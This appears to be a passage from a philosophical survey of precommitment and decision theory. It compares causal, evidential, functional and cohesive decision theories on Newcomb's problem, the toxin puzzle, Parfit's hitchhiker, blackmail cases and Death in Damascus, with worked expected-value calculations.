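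Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, works out a more exact test for individual commitments. He adapts David Hume's story of two neighbouring farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week, and the other's a week later. Both do better if they harvest together. The first farmer is about to retire to Florida and doesn't care about his neighbour, so once he has had help, he would only lose by helping in return. The neighbour knows this and will help only if the first farmer sincerely assures him that he will return the help. But the first farmer can't sincerely promise to do what he believes he will have good reason not to do, so each harvests alone.

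Gauthier concludes that the farmer has misunderstood his reasons. He argues that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible, counting both the acts it recommends and the acts it makes possible, such as giving a believable assurance. When the time comes to honour a commitment, the agent should therefore compare how well she expects her life to go if she honours it with how well it would have gone had she never made it. If honouring it is at least as good, she should honour it, even if breaking it would now be better. If honouring it is worse, the commitment was foolish and she should do whatever is best from here on.

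Suppose an agent offers $100 for something that the owner would have sold for $50. If it is worth $100 to her, she is no worse off than if she had made no offer, so she should pay. But if she promises to meet someone, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview, she may break the promise, because keeping it would leave her worse off than if she had never made it. As it stands, the test also makes it irrational to carry out a threat that has failed, because doing so normally leaves her worse off than if she had never threatened. Gauthier saw that this contradicted his earlier defence of deterrence.

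A past benefit can count heavily in this kind of comparison. Parfit (2001) imagines a man whose disposition to ignore threats once saved his life. Somebody now threatens to blow him up unless he hands over a coconut. On Gauthier's view as Parfit presents it, the man should keep the coconut and die, because the disposition has done him more good than it will now do him harm. Parfit grants that such a view has some appeal for promises, where the agent has gained from being trustworthy.

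According to Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, intentions help people who have limited time to deliberate and need to coordinate with others and with their own later acts. In his example, he intends to fly home on Sunday evening and meet a friend that afternoon, so he has to find a way to the airport and can't take the afternoon limousine. He can then compare a cab with a bus without reconsidering the rest of his plan. This works only if intentions are resistant to reconsideration. Rethinking a plan takes time and can disrupt other plans that depend on it, so it can be reasonable to keep a plan that one would have dropped on reflection. Bratman considers this reasonable if the habit of not reconsidering serves the agent's desires well enough over the long run.

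Bratman adds that an agent should reconsider her plan if it is obvious to her that she would do better to drop it, even allowing for the time and effort of rethinking, and she has no reason to distrust her own judgement. He wants to avoid what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called "rule-worship", which is following a rule adopted for its good consequences even when breaking it would plainly have better ones. Meacham groups Bratman with Gauthier and McClennen as offering theories that would keep Eve in the Garden once she had planned to stop. Bratman's exception makes this doubtful for his theory, because when Satan offers Eve the piece after her last planned one, it is obvious to her that taking it is better than refusing.

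### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes a case that tests resolve without any help from binding. A billionaire shows someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether she does. She doesn't have to drink it to be paid, and the money will already be in her account when the time comes to drink. She will then be much like someone looking at a full box B. The million is already there, and the day of illness takes the place of the $1,000 left behind.

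She can't earn the money by planning to change her mind after midnight, because then she doesn't intend to drink. The billionaire's contract forbids arrangements that would give her another reason to drink, such as hiring a hitman to kill her if she doesn't, or signing an agreement to give all her wealth to the political party she likes least if she doesn't. It also forbids hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. She has to make up her mind in the ordinary way, knowing that by tomorrow afternoon she will have no reason to drink and a strong reason not to.

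Kavka thinks she can't form the intention, or only with extreme difficulty. On his account, intentions are dispositions to act that are based on reasons for acting. She has excellent reasons to *intend* to drink but no reason to drink, and she can't form an intention just because it would pay, any more than she can form a belief for that reason. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports that most philosophers who discuss the puzzle agree that an ordinary rational agent couldn't form the intention simply by deciding to.

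Gauthier accepts that a rational person can't intend to do something she expects to be irrational, but he denies that drinking would be irrational. By his test, she should drink because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. She can work this out tonight, so nothing prevents her from forming the intention. Her reason for drinking comes from her reason for intending to drink, which reverses the usual order.

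To make this less strange, Gauthier imagines that the woman could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of her intention, the arrangement would be worth a miserable night. Making up her mind to drink would earn the same million without the couch, so Gauthier concludes that it must be rational too. This shows that being able to make up her mind would be useful, which Kavka never denied, but not that drinking would be rational, because on the couch she never has to choose to drink.

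McClennen also recommends drinking, in a version where the scanner tests whether she has the capacity to carry out her plan. He thinks Bratman should agree, because Bratman values stable intentions partly for the coordination they make possible, and the toxin puzzle can be seen as a problem of coordinating tonight's self with tomorrow's. Bratman replies that by the afternoon it will be obvious to her that drinking is silly, so his limit applies and she should reconsider. Alberts's *Bratman on Intending* discusses a later paper in which Bratman looked for a position between resolution and sophistication that he called the no-regret theory. He argued that resolution leaves people unable to respond when their ranking of options changes, and that sophistication can't explain why they should sometimes stick to an intention despite their current ranking.

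Whether someone can form the intention therefore depends on what she believes about rationality. If she agrees with Kavka, she will fail the scan. If she agrees with Gauthier, she can pass it, win the million and then be ill from the toxin. This doesn't show that Gauthier is right, since a false belief could also win her the million. He considers the objection that it may be rational to convince oneself of something false about rationality, and replies that the comparison with belief is misleading. Beliefs aim at truth, whether or not the truth is useful, but he thinks that only an agent's own aims determine which ways of deliberating are rational for her. Someone who thinks that a rational act must be the best of those now available will reject that premise, and the toxin puzzle gives them no new reason to accept it.

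In a concession to resolute choice, Bratman conjectures that the designer of an artificial planner could reasonably build it in as a strategy if it had the best long-run effects. The designer has to justify only the strategy, whereas a person reflecting on her own choices has to justify to herself both the strategy and the particular act in front of her. An agent built this way is more like Ulysses, who is bound, than the captain who holds his course by his own resolve.

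### Hypothetical precommitment

An agent who made no plan before the forecast has nothing to be resolute about. Meacham's *cohesive decision theory* still tells her to act as though she had planned well. Under this rule, she should perform the act picked out by the comprehensive strategy with the highest cohesive expected utility:

CoEU(*CS*) = Σᵢ *ic*(*wᵢ* : *CS*) × *iu*(*wᵢ*)

- *CS* is the supposition that she acts in accordance with a particular comprehensive strategy, which covers every decision problem she might face.
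- *wᵢ* is one complete way the world might be, and the sum runs over all of them.
- *ic*(*wᵢ* : *CS*) is her initial credence in *wᵢ*, her degree of belief at the outset, on the supposition that she follows the strategy.
- *iu*(*wᵢ*) is her initial utility for *wᵢ*.

The colon is a placeholder that allows two versions of the theory. In the evidential version, *ic*(*wᵢ* : *CS*) is the probability of *wᵢ* given that she follows the strategy. In the causal version, it is the probability that *wᵢ* would come about if she followed it. Meacham offers several answers to the question of who or what supplies the initial credences.

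Suppose for simplicity that the transparent boxes are the only problem the agent will ever face. Under the evidential version, the strategy "one box if box B is full, both if it is empty" is worth $990,010 and "both boxes whatever I see" is worth $11,000, the same as under FDT, so she takes one box when she sees the million. The rule is updateless, like FDT, but it doesn't require her to suppose that a fixed function returns something other than what it returns. She only has to consider following a different strategy, which is an ordinary possibility. The causal version recommends one box only if following the strategy could have influenced the forecast.

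Meacham points out that his theory doesn't require agents to have willpower, plans or foresight, or to have committed themselves earlier. Like CDT and EDT, it prescribes an act for each decision problem. Several people objected that an agent should do what seems reasonable by her current beliefs, not her initial ones. Meacham replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current beliefs, the objection assumes its conclusion. He thinks decision rules should be judged by whether they give the intuitively correct answers, and that his does well compared with standard theory. This modest defence won't persuade someone whose intuition is to take the $1,000 in plain view.

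Whether the agent actually made the commitment also matters in practice. Meacham describes an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere at the local bar but expects that she would start drinking if she went. Under EDT, she should stay home. Under cohesive decision theory, she should go, because the best whole-life strategy is to go and not drink, and the theory evaluates each strategy on the assumption that she follows it. If she had bound herself not to drink, that assumption would be true and the advice would be good. If she hadn't, the advice may be terrible, and Meacham lists it among the counterintuitive results of his theory.

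Eve has a different problem. No strategy is best for her, so Meacham's rule accepts any that comes close enough to the upper limit of 1, such as stopping after a hundred pieces or after a million. Meacham's only defence of the rule here is that it permits her to stop at some point. But for every piece, some acceptable strategy includes taking it, so if Eve never settled on one strategy, she could keep taking pieces forever without doing anything the rule forbids. A real plan would solve this by singling out one of the many good strategies, but a hypothetical commitment can't, because nothing determines which of them she would have chosen.

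### Spohn, Fisher and Newcomb's Revenge

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2011 that causal decision theorists should take one box. According to Schwarz, Spohn advises them to bind themselves pre-emptively, without waiting to learn whether they will ever face a Newcomb's problem, by becoming agents who blindly take one box in any such problem.

Schwarz shows how to get from there to hypothetical precommitment. The agent might prepare for more than Newcomb's problem by turning herself into someone who blindly makes whatever choices successful agents make in any situation. It is then a short step to saying that she should instead deliberately choose the acts that successful agents are disposed to choose. Schwarz places Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory in the resulting family, along with FDT and cohesive decision theory. Fisher's theory belongs with hypothetical precommitment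 because his agent still decides when she acts and needs no earlier commitment.

Schwarz uses a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge to show that a disposition to take one box isn't always an advantage. As in the original Newcomb's problem, the agent can take just an opaque box or also take a transparent box containing $1,000. But here a demon has worked out what she would do in the *original* problem, and has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she would take both boxes there. Everyone should take both boxes in the new case, since the opaque box's contents don't depend on what they choose in it. Agents disposed to take one box in the original problem then leave with $1,000, while those disposed to take both leave with $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to call this case less fair or less likely than the original.

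If neither predictor makes mistakes, the disposition to take one box gains $999,000 in the original problem and loses $1,000,000 in the Revenge. It is therefore worth having only if the original is at least about 0.1% more likely than the Revenge. One commenter replied that the original is far more likely, because people constantly decide whether to trust others based on their character, while demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. Schwarz suspected that this reply assumes people care only about money or years in prison. Most people also value honesty and their reputation, and once those values are included, many everyday cases no longer resemble Newcomb's problem. Whoever is right, the case for binding oneself pre-emptively depends on what kinds of predictor there are. In cohesive decision theory, the initial credences account for this, because a comprehensive strategy covers both problems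 at once.

### Whether the inability to bind is an excuse

Arntzenius and colleagues defend standard decision theory even though following it gets Eve expelled from the Garden. They accept that if she can't bind herself, and her choices don't influence one another, she is rationally required to take every piece. They argue that people make individual decisions at particular times, so a rule about whole sequences of decisions couldn't motivate them, and that Eve can't be criticised if each of her choices is rational. To make this easier to accept, they replace her with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece and concerned only for Eve. Adviser 37 is certain that his advice won't affect what the others say, so he should recommend taking piece 37. The same is true of every other adviser, so Eve loses the Garden even though none of them has advised her badly.

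Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that people like Eve suffer because they can't bind themselves, not because they are irrational. They explicitly deny that lacking the ability to bind oneself is a deficiency in rationality, though Schwarz takes them to hold that an ideally rational agent needs this ability. Meacham generalises their defence into the *Binding Principle*: if a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory.

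The Binding Principle would help EDT more than CDT. In a case from Arntzenius, the Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. An EDT agent always backs the Red Sox, because that bet wins more if she is going to win and loses less if she isn't. She can expect to lose $7 over the series. A CDT agent ignores the predictor, backs the Yankees and can expect to gain $7. But if the EDT agent could bind herself before the predictor spoke, she would bind herself to the Yankees and do as well as the CDT agent. She could also bind herself to taking one box before looking into the transparent boxes. A CDT agent whose predictor made the forecast before she was born gains nothing from binding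 herself, so she has no excuse under the principle.

Meacham thinks the principle is false. He compares it to a defence of CDT in the story where Death has predicted whether a man will go to Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting for him there. Whichever city the man leans towards, the other looks better according to CDT. If he could decide by tossing a coin that Death couldn't predict, this problem would go away and he would have a 50% chance of surviving. But that would be a different and much better situation, so it doesn't show whether CDT handles the original one well. Similarly, the claim that Eve would be fine if she could bind herself is about a different situation from the one she is in.

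He does accept the weaker principle that a bad result doesn't count against a decision rule if no rule could avoid it without the agent binding herself. This doesn't help standard theory, because cohesive decision theory doesn't require Eve to leave the Garden even when she can't bind herself. The transparent boxes are a clearer case, since one strategy is clearly best there and cohesive decision theory requires the agent to follow it. An evidential decision theorist who can't bind herself before looking therefore has to argue that a rule that would have made her rich is still the wrong one, because she can't claim that every rule would have made her poor.

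### A mechanism, a capacity or a norm

Binding requires a mechanism, such as a device or an enforceable contract, that is in place early enough to influence the predictor's forecast. An agent who first hears of Newcomb's problem after the forecast is made will have had no such mechanism in place, unless she followed Spohn's advice long before she knew she would need it.

Resolve depends on the ability to keep to a plan when breaking it looks better. An agent facing Newcomb's problem may be very good at this and still never have planned to take one box. By Gauthier's test, she has no earlier commitment that conflicts with taking both boxes, so she should do what is best from then on, which for Gauthier means whatever has the best consequences.

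Hypothetical precommitment assumes that an agent ought to act as she would have bound herself to act, even if she had no warning. In its evidential version, this norm tells her to take one box. Of the three kinds of precommitment, only the hypothetical kind competes with FDT over what an unprepared agent should do. A causal decision theorist can challenge both views by asking why the agent should give up $1,000 when nothing she does now can affect the million.

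## Cases in which precommitment and functional decision theory agree

Causal decision theorists object to taking one box in Newcomb's problem because nothing the agent does after the forecast can affect whether the million is there. The objection doesn't apply to an agent who commits herself before the forecast, since her commitment helps cause the forecast. Several other puzzles also allow early commitment. In each, an ordinary CDT agent who can bind herself early enough does what an FDT agent does without binding herself.

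### Parfit's hitchhiker

An agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops. The driver will take her to the city only if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. Nobody can make her pay once she arrives, but the driver can tell with 99% accuracy whether people are lying. Yudkowsky and Soares, who take the case from Parfit, count being left to die as a loss of $1,000,000.

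A CDT agent who reaches the city keeps her $1,000, because the rescue is over and paying for it can't help her. An EDT agent also keeps her money, because paying would only be evidence that she was $1,000 poorer. Either agent can foresee this in the desert, so she can't honestly say that she would pay, and the driver will probably leave her there.

Now suppose that the CDT agent has a phone and can order her bank to transfer the fare when she reaches the city, with no way to cancel. When she tells the driver that the money will come, she is telling the truth. With probability 0.99 the driver recognises this, and the ride costs her $1,000. With probability 0.01 the driver takes her for a liar and leaves her to die. Her expected loss is:

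0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

Without the order, she will refuse to pay on arrival. With probability 0.99 the driver sees through her and drives off, and with probability 0.01 she gets a free ride:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Ordering the transfer saves her $979,010 in expectation, so under CDT she should order it. An FDT agent compares the same two sums but can wait until she is at the cash machine, after the rescue. She asks what would follow if her decision procedure returned "pay" or "refuse" on arrival, and she pays.

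Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is the transparent Newcomb problem in another setting. The rescue corresponds to the full box, and the fare to the $1,000 left behind. Adding $1,001,000 to every outcome for the hitchhiker gives the payoffs of the transparent boxes, so the gap between the two policies is $979,010 in both problems. They wonder why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. Perhaps dying in the desert is more vivid than an empty box, or perhaps people dislike betraying someone who saved their life.

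Gauthier's test suggests another reason why some people would pay the driver but take both boxes. The hitchhiker assured the driver that she would pay, and the test says she should keep her word because paying leaves her $999,000 better off than if she had given no assurance and been left behind. Someone looking at two full boxes has usually made no promise, so the test gives her no reason to leave the $1,000. People who choose differently in the two cases may think they should keep useful commitments only if they have actually made them.

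### Mechanical blackmail

The hitchhiker benefits from a commitment to pay, but sometimes an agent does better by committing to refuse. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. The program sends the agent a letter when it starts, and the blackmailer can't stop the program once it is running. She therefore starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

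An agent who follows CDT or EDT pays when the letter comes, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. A blackmailer who predicts perfectly foresees this, so she starts the program. If the agent could bind herself to refuse before the blackmailer made her prediction, no letter would come. For a CDT agent, that commitment is worth $1,000, the amount the agent would otherwise pay. An FDT agent would refuse to pay if she got the letter, so the blackmailer never sends it.

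The choice is less obvious if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. Let *e* be the probability that she wrongly expects an agent who would refuse to pay up. The two policies then have these expected costs:

- Pay: $1,000, because the blackmailer always targets an agent who would pay.
- Refuse: *e* × $1,000,000, because the program runs only by mistake but then does its full damage.

Refusing costs less than paying when *e* is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares use an error rate of 0.09%, at which refusing costs $900 on average and an FDT agent refuses. They add that she would pay at a rate of 0.011%, but this must be a misprint, since refusing would then cost only $110. At 0.11% refusing would cost $1,100, and she would pay. A CDT agent deciding in advance what to bind herself to compares the same costs, so she also switches from refusing to paying at 0.1%. Above that rate she doesn't need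 to bind herself, because she would pay anyway.

If the blackmailer wrongly starts the program, both agents lose $1,000,000 that paying $1,000 would have saved. By then the bound agent cannot pay, whereas the FDT agent can but chooses not to.

A commitment to refuse is useful only if it affects the blackmailer's prediction. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, makes a similar point about a game that he takes from McClennen. Row can trust Column or play safe, and Column can play fair or grab. The payoffs are listed with Row's first:

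| | Column plays fair | Column grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays safe | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column does better by grabbing, whatever Row does. Row expects this and plays safe, so each gets 2. If Column binds herself to play fair and Row knows it, Row trusts her and Column gets 3. But if Row doesn't find out, Row still plays safe and Column gets only 1, less than the 2 she would get without committing. Binding herself may also reduce Column's payoff. In Yudkowsky's example it reduces her 3 to 2.8, a loss she would avoid if Row could predict that she would play fair.

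### Death in Damascus

A CDT agent who hasn't bound herself knows what she will do in the hitchhiker and blackmail cases, but she can't settle on an answer in Death in Damascus. Death meets her in Damascus and announces that they will meet again tomorrow. Death will go to the city listed in an appointment book, whose entry is a perfect prediction of where she will be. She can stay in Damascus or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, she values survival at $1,000,000.

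CDT always favours whichever city she doesn't expect to choose. The philosopher James Joyce proposes that she adjust her beliefs until neither option looks better. Let *p* be her probability of staying, which is also her probability that Death will be in Damascus. Staying is then worth (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000, and fleeing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 − $1,000. These are equal when *p* = 0.5005. If she stays with that probability, she flees 49.95% of the time, wastes $499.50 on average and always dies.

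If she could bind herself before Death's entry went into the book, her commitment would determine the entry. Death would find her in either city, but committing to Damascus would save her the $1,000 cost of fleeing. An FDT agent reaches the same conclusion after meeting Death, reasoning that Death will be wherever she goes, so she should stay and keep her money.

Early commitment helps more in two related cases from *Cheating Death in Damascus*, where the agent values her life at $1,000. In Random Coin, which comes from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, travel is free and she can pay $1 for a coin whose toss Death can't predict. A CDT agent who thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city values going to either one at $500. She values tossing the coin at only $499, so she turns it down, although she knows she will die without it. If she could commit before Death made the prediction, she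 would compare $499 with $0 and commit to buying the coin. An FDT agent buys it without any commitment.

In Death on Olympus, she can also climb Mount Olympus for $1,001. If she dies there, she gets to talk to the gods afterwards, which is worth $1,501 to her, so she ends up $500 better off. If she climbs and survives, she is $1 worse off. Wherever Death is waiting, going to either city is better for her than climbing, so every standard version of CDT rules out the climb. But if she goes to a city, she will die and gain nothing. An agent who could bind herself before Death's prediction would therefore commit to the climb and gain $500. An FDT agent also climbs. As in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent who can commit early chooses an act that she would reject if she were still free to choose.

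### The smoking lesion

A good account of commitment should also explain when committing is pointless. In his original paper, Nozick asked those who would take one box how Newcomb's problem differs from cases like the smoking lesion. In both, one option is better whatever the facts are, but choosing it is evidence of a bad outcome. Gibbard and Harper thought the two problems had the same structure.

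Yudkowsky answered Nozick by asking what an agent would want to commit to in advance. A CDT agent would accept one of the two devices described earlier, the one that makes her take one box, and turn down the one that stops her smoking. If *p* is her probability of having the lesion, her chance of avoiding cancer is worth *p* × $10,000 + (1 − *p*) × $990,000 to her with or without the second device. That device would only deprive her of smoking, which is worth $1,000 to her. She therefore takes one box and smokes, as an FDT agent would, without needing the idea of subjunctive dependence.

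In Yudkowsky's example, a gene makes people chew gum and makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses, which chewing gum helps prevent. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die of an abscess, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Gum-chewers die more often overall because most of them have the gene. An agent who bound herself to avoid gum would only raise her risk, by ten percentage points if she has the gene and by three if she doesn't.

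Early commitment can also correct EDT. In another of Yudkowsky's cases, Newcomb's Soda, researchers give each participant one of two sodas at random. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other for vanilla. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda will later receive $1,000,000. Participants then choose an ice cream, and anyone who eats vanilla gets an extra $1,000. In past trials, 90% of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

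After drinking her soda, an EDT agent values chocolate ice cream at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so she eats chocolate. Before drinking it, she has a 50% chance of the $1,000,000 whichever flavor she commits to, because her commitment is no evidence about which soda she will be randomly assigned. Committing to vanilla is worth $501,000 and committing to chocolate is worth $500,000, so she commits to vanilla if she can. A CDT agent would eat vanilla without any commitment.

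Yudkowsky and Soares consider the smoking lesion a badly confused problem. The lesion works by making people like smoking, so the agent has to be unsure of her own desires. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking could no longer be evidence of the lesion. They recommend that philosophers stop using the problem, and offer XOR blackmail, which makes a similar point. A house may have termites, which would cause $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and perfectly accurate predictor finds out whether the house has termites, and sends the owner a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't.

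An EDT agent who gets the letter pays, because paying means that she has no termites. Let *t* be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. A policy of paying costs *t* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *t*) × $1,000, and a policy of refusing costs *t* × $1,000,000. An EDT agent who can bind herself before the letter arrives therefore commits to refusing. CDT and FDT agents refuse without having to bind themselves.

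### Decision rules as causes

MacDermott and colleagues give a general explanation of why advance commitment and FDT lead to the same choices. They add a second layer to an ordinary causal graph, in which each variable has a *mechanism*, another variable that determines how it responds to its causes. The mechanism for the agent's act is her decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from her rule to her act, and another runs from her rule to the mechanism for the forecast, because an accurate predictor responds to the rule she follows.

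A CDT agent intervenes on her act, so the act no longer depends on her rule and the forecast does not change. Intervening on the rule would change both the act and the forecast.

With transparent boxes, there is also an arrow from the forecast to her act, because she sees what the predictor put in box B before choosing. Intervening on the rule is no longer enough. If she also updates on seeing a full box, she fixes the result of the forecast, so changing the rule can't affect it and leaving the $1,000 looks like a pure loss. It wouldn't help to ignore what she sees while still intervening on the act, because the act has no influence on the forecast. To act as she would have bound herself to act, she has to choose a rule and also evaluate it without updating on what she has seen. In the notation used earlier for CDT and FDT, with *r* for a decision rule, this gives:

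- Updateless CDT = the rule *r* that maximises E(*V* | do(Rule = *r*)), using a graph of physical causes
- FDT = the rule *r* that maximises E(*V* | do(Rule = *r*)), using a graph that also shows what depends logically on the rule

The formulas are the same and only the graphs differ. This comparison treats an FDT agent as choosing a whole rule, although in equation (4) she chooses only what to do given her present observation. Updateless CDT closely resembles the causal version of Meacham's cohesive decision theory, and both apply even to an agent who never made a commitment.

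MacDermott and colleagues compare six theories, which differ in how they treat dependence and in whether they update on observations. The last column covers a *prisoner's dilemma* between two agents with identical source code. Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

| Theory | What the agent evaluates | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Identical twin |
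|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | The act as evidence, after updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | The act's physical effects, after updating | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | What depends logically on the act, after updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | The rule as evidence | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | The rule's physical effects | One box | One box | Defect |
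| FDT | What depends logically on the rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT and FDT disagree only in the twin case, where the agent can't physically influence the twin's rule. MacDermott and colleagues treat the physical and logical graphs as the same in both versions of Newcomb's problem, so the two theories must give the same answer there. The table also shows that an FDT agent leaves behind $1,000 it can see because it is updateless. An updateful FDT agent also counts logical dependence, although its graph reverses the arrow between the rule and the act. It still takes both boxes when they are transparent, because it updates on what it sees. An agent who commits before looking can get the updateless part of FDT from ordinary causal reasoning.

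Updateless CDT also has a practical advantage over FDT, because an experiment could reveal its graph. Researchers could randomly assign decision rules to similar agents, have each agent face the problem, and record how well it does. No such test yet exists for FDT's graph. MacDermott and colleagues suspect that updateless EDT could replace FDT for most purposes, because it needs only observed correlations and seems to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers consider poorly defined, such as the smoking lesion.

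### The condition for agreement

An agent who binds herself early is following ordinary CDT at that moment. For each rule, she asks how well things would go if she committed to it. Suppose committing has no drawbacks of its own and nobody rewards or punishes commitment as such. Then a commitment affects the outcome only through the rule it puts in place, so she ranks the rules as updateless CDT does.

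To compare her with an FDT agent, let *f* stand for one possible state of everything else that affects the outcome, such as the forecast, the entry in Death's book or the presence of termites. Let *v*(*r*, *f*) be the value of following rule *r* in that state. The two agents give each rule these values:

- Early binding: Σ P(*f* | do(commit to *r*)) × *v*(*r*, *f*)
- FDT: Σ P(*f* | do(procedure's output = *r*)) × *v*(*r*, *f*)

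Both sums run over every possible *f*. They are equal for every rule if the probabilities in them are equal, which is sure to happen under two conditions:

- Whatever varies with the agent's policy in FDT's graph is an effect of the policy she fixes, and varies with it to the same degree.
- Both agents start from the same beliefs, held before the observations that the policy covers.

Yudkowsky and Soares state a similar condition for acts. CDT, EDT and FDT agree when everything correlated with the agent's act is an effect of it. If the agent binds itself early, CDT and FDT also agree in cases with a predictor, because a policy fixed before the forecast can influence it in a way that a later act can't.

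The policy that CDT recommends in advance therefore depends on how far in advance the agent considers it and on how the predictor works. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider a case much like Meacham's forecast before birth, in which the predictor relies on the agent's DNA at birth. At any later time, CDT still recommends committing to both boxes. It would recommend committing to one box only if she imagined herself before birth, choosing her own genes. Cooper and colleagues note that CDT and EDT recommend the same policy in advance if she considers it early enough for all the dependence to be causal.

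Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, points out that thinking about the problem before the forecast is made might influence the forecast. He therefore gives his participants plenty of time to think after the boxes are filled, which preserves the conflict between CDT and EDT. He also argues that a predictor could do well enough to create this conflict by using ordinary statistical patterns. She might know a participant's age, school grades and place of birth, none of which a commitment made that morning would change. But if the forecast relied only on birthplace, an FDT agent wouldn't regard it as depending on her decision procedure either, so both accounts would recommend taking both boxes. The commitment's timing can make the accounts disagree only if the forecast depends on how the agent decides and comes too early for her commitment to influence it fully.

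Precommitment and functional decision theory (FDT) may recommend the same act even when they value it differently. In Newcomb's problem, a free commitment to one box is worth making if it raises the probability of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points, because 0.001 × $1,000,000 equals the $1,000 the agent gives up. If the forecast is based mostly on her childhood and only slightly on her recent behavior, an early binder would value her commitment at much less than FDT's $979,000, but she would still take one box.

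The condition about beliefs matters when the agent learns something before she commits. If she already knows how a gamble turned out, she ignores the outcomes that didn't happen, whereas an FDT agent may still count them. This difference doesn't arise for the hitchhiker, the blackmailer's target or the man in Damascus if they commit before seeing the city, the letter or Death.

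## A standing commitment and the predictions made before it

An agent who relies on precommitment has to anticipate each predictor. Before the driver judges her, the hitchhiker needs a phone and a bank that accepts irrevocable orders. The blackmailer's target has to commit in advance to not paying someone she may never have heard of. Yudkowsky and Soares object that such precommitments take foresight and planning and can use up resources, and they call reliance on them "inelegant, expensive, and impractical".

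Even so, many people who take one box seem to have commitment in mind. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, few of the students who favoured one box followed EDT. They argued that committing to one box would make it likely that the million was there. After some discussion, many agreed that this also supported taking one box when both boxes are transparent, where EDT recommends taking both. The argument works for someone who learns of the predictor early enough to commit before the prediction is made. A commitment could help anyone else only if she already had it before she learned of the predictor.

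### One commitment for every case

Schmied proposes a commitment of this kind. His argument for it, which he calls "commitment theory", has four steps:

1. In some situations, an agent does better if she has bound herself beforehand.
2. She can therefore commit herself now to doing whatever it would have been good to be committed to.
3. Making this general commitment is good by definition, so she should make it as soon as possible.
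4. Once she has made it, she chooses as an FDT agent does.

He supports the first step with a milder variant of mechanical blackmail, in which the agent can pay $100 to keep an embarrassing fact private. Everyone agrees that she should commit to refusing if she can do so beforehand. The second step replaces that commitment and all others like it with a single standing commitment, which Schmied calls the "great commitment". He invites readers to make it on the count of three. They can work out exactly what it covers later.

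Suppose the hitchhiker made this commitment years ago and has never thought about deserts. At the cash machine, she would like to keep her $1,000. She asks what she would have committed to if she had known what was coming. The answer is to pay, so she does. The driver foresaw this and picked her up. Schmied considers this an advantage over ordinary dispositions and rules. He calls those "leaky" approximations because they fail in situations nobody considered when forming them. He makes the same criticism of "Global CDT", the philosopher William MacAskill's proposal to judge personalities, dispositions and rules by CDT's standard.

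The standing commitment also explains why a commitment the agent never made should matter. The hitchhiker never committed to paying this driver, but she did commit to acting as if she had, so her actual commitment requires her to follow the hypothetical one. However, she made the actual commitment at a particular time, and some predictors may have made their predictions before then.

Schmied thinks people can change their later behaviour just by thinking, without any device. For example, someone might tell herself in the evening to get up early and then do so, although she doesn't feel like it in the morning. He describes the great commitment as a deep psychological change, a kind of loyalty to one's past self. One reader reported that part of their mind began trying to make the commitment during the countdown, while another part protested that it would be extremely stupid to do so without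 thinking it through. The reader also doubted that just reading the words could be enough.

In his series *Decision theory and metaphysics*, Schmied presents commitment theory as a mundane, uncontroversial starting point, not his final view, and then defends the metaphysical claims he thinks FDT needs. Commitment theory is a good starting point only if people who reject those claims, including causal decision theorists, have reason to accept it.

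### Good by definition?

It is trivially true that the best commitment to have is the best one to have. But this doesn't settle which boxes the agent should take, because the value of a commitment depends on who is making predictions and how they respond. In Schwarz's Newcomb's Revenge, the demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Suppose an agent will face each problem once and neither predictor makes mistakes:

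| Her commitment for the original problem | Original problem | Newcomb's Revenge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,002,000 |

The table assumes that everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge. An agent committed to taking one box in the original problem misses the Revenge's million because of that commitment. She would end up $1,000 richer overall if she were committed to taking both boxes in the original problem too.

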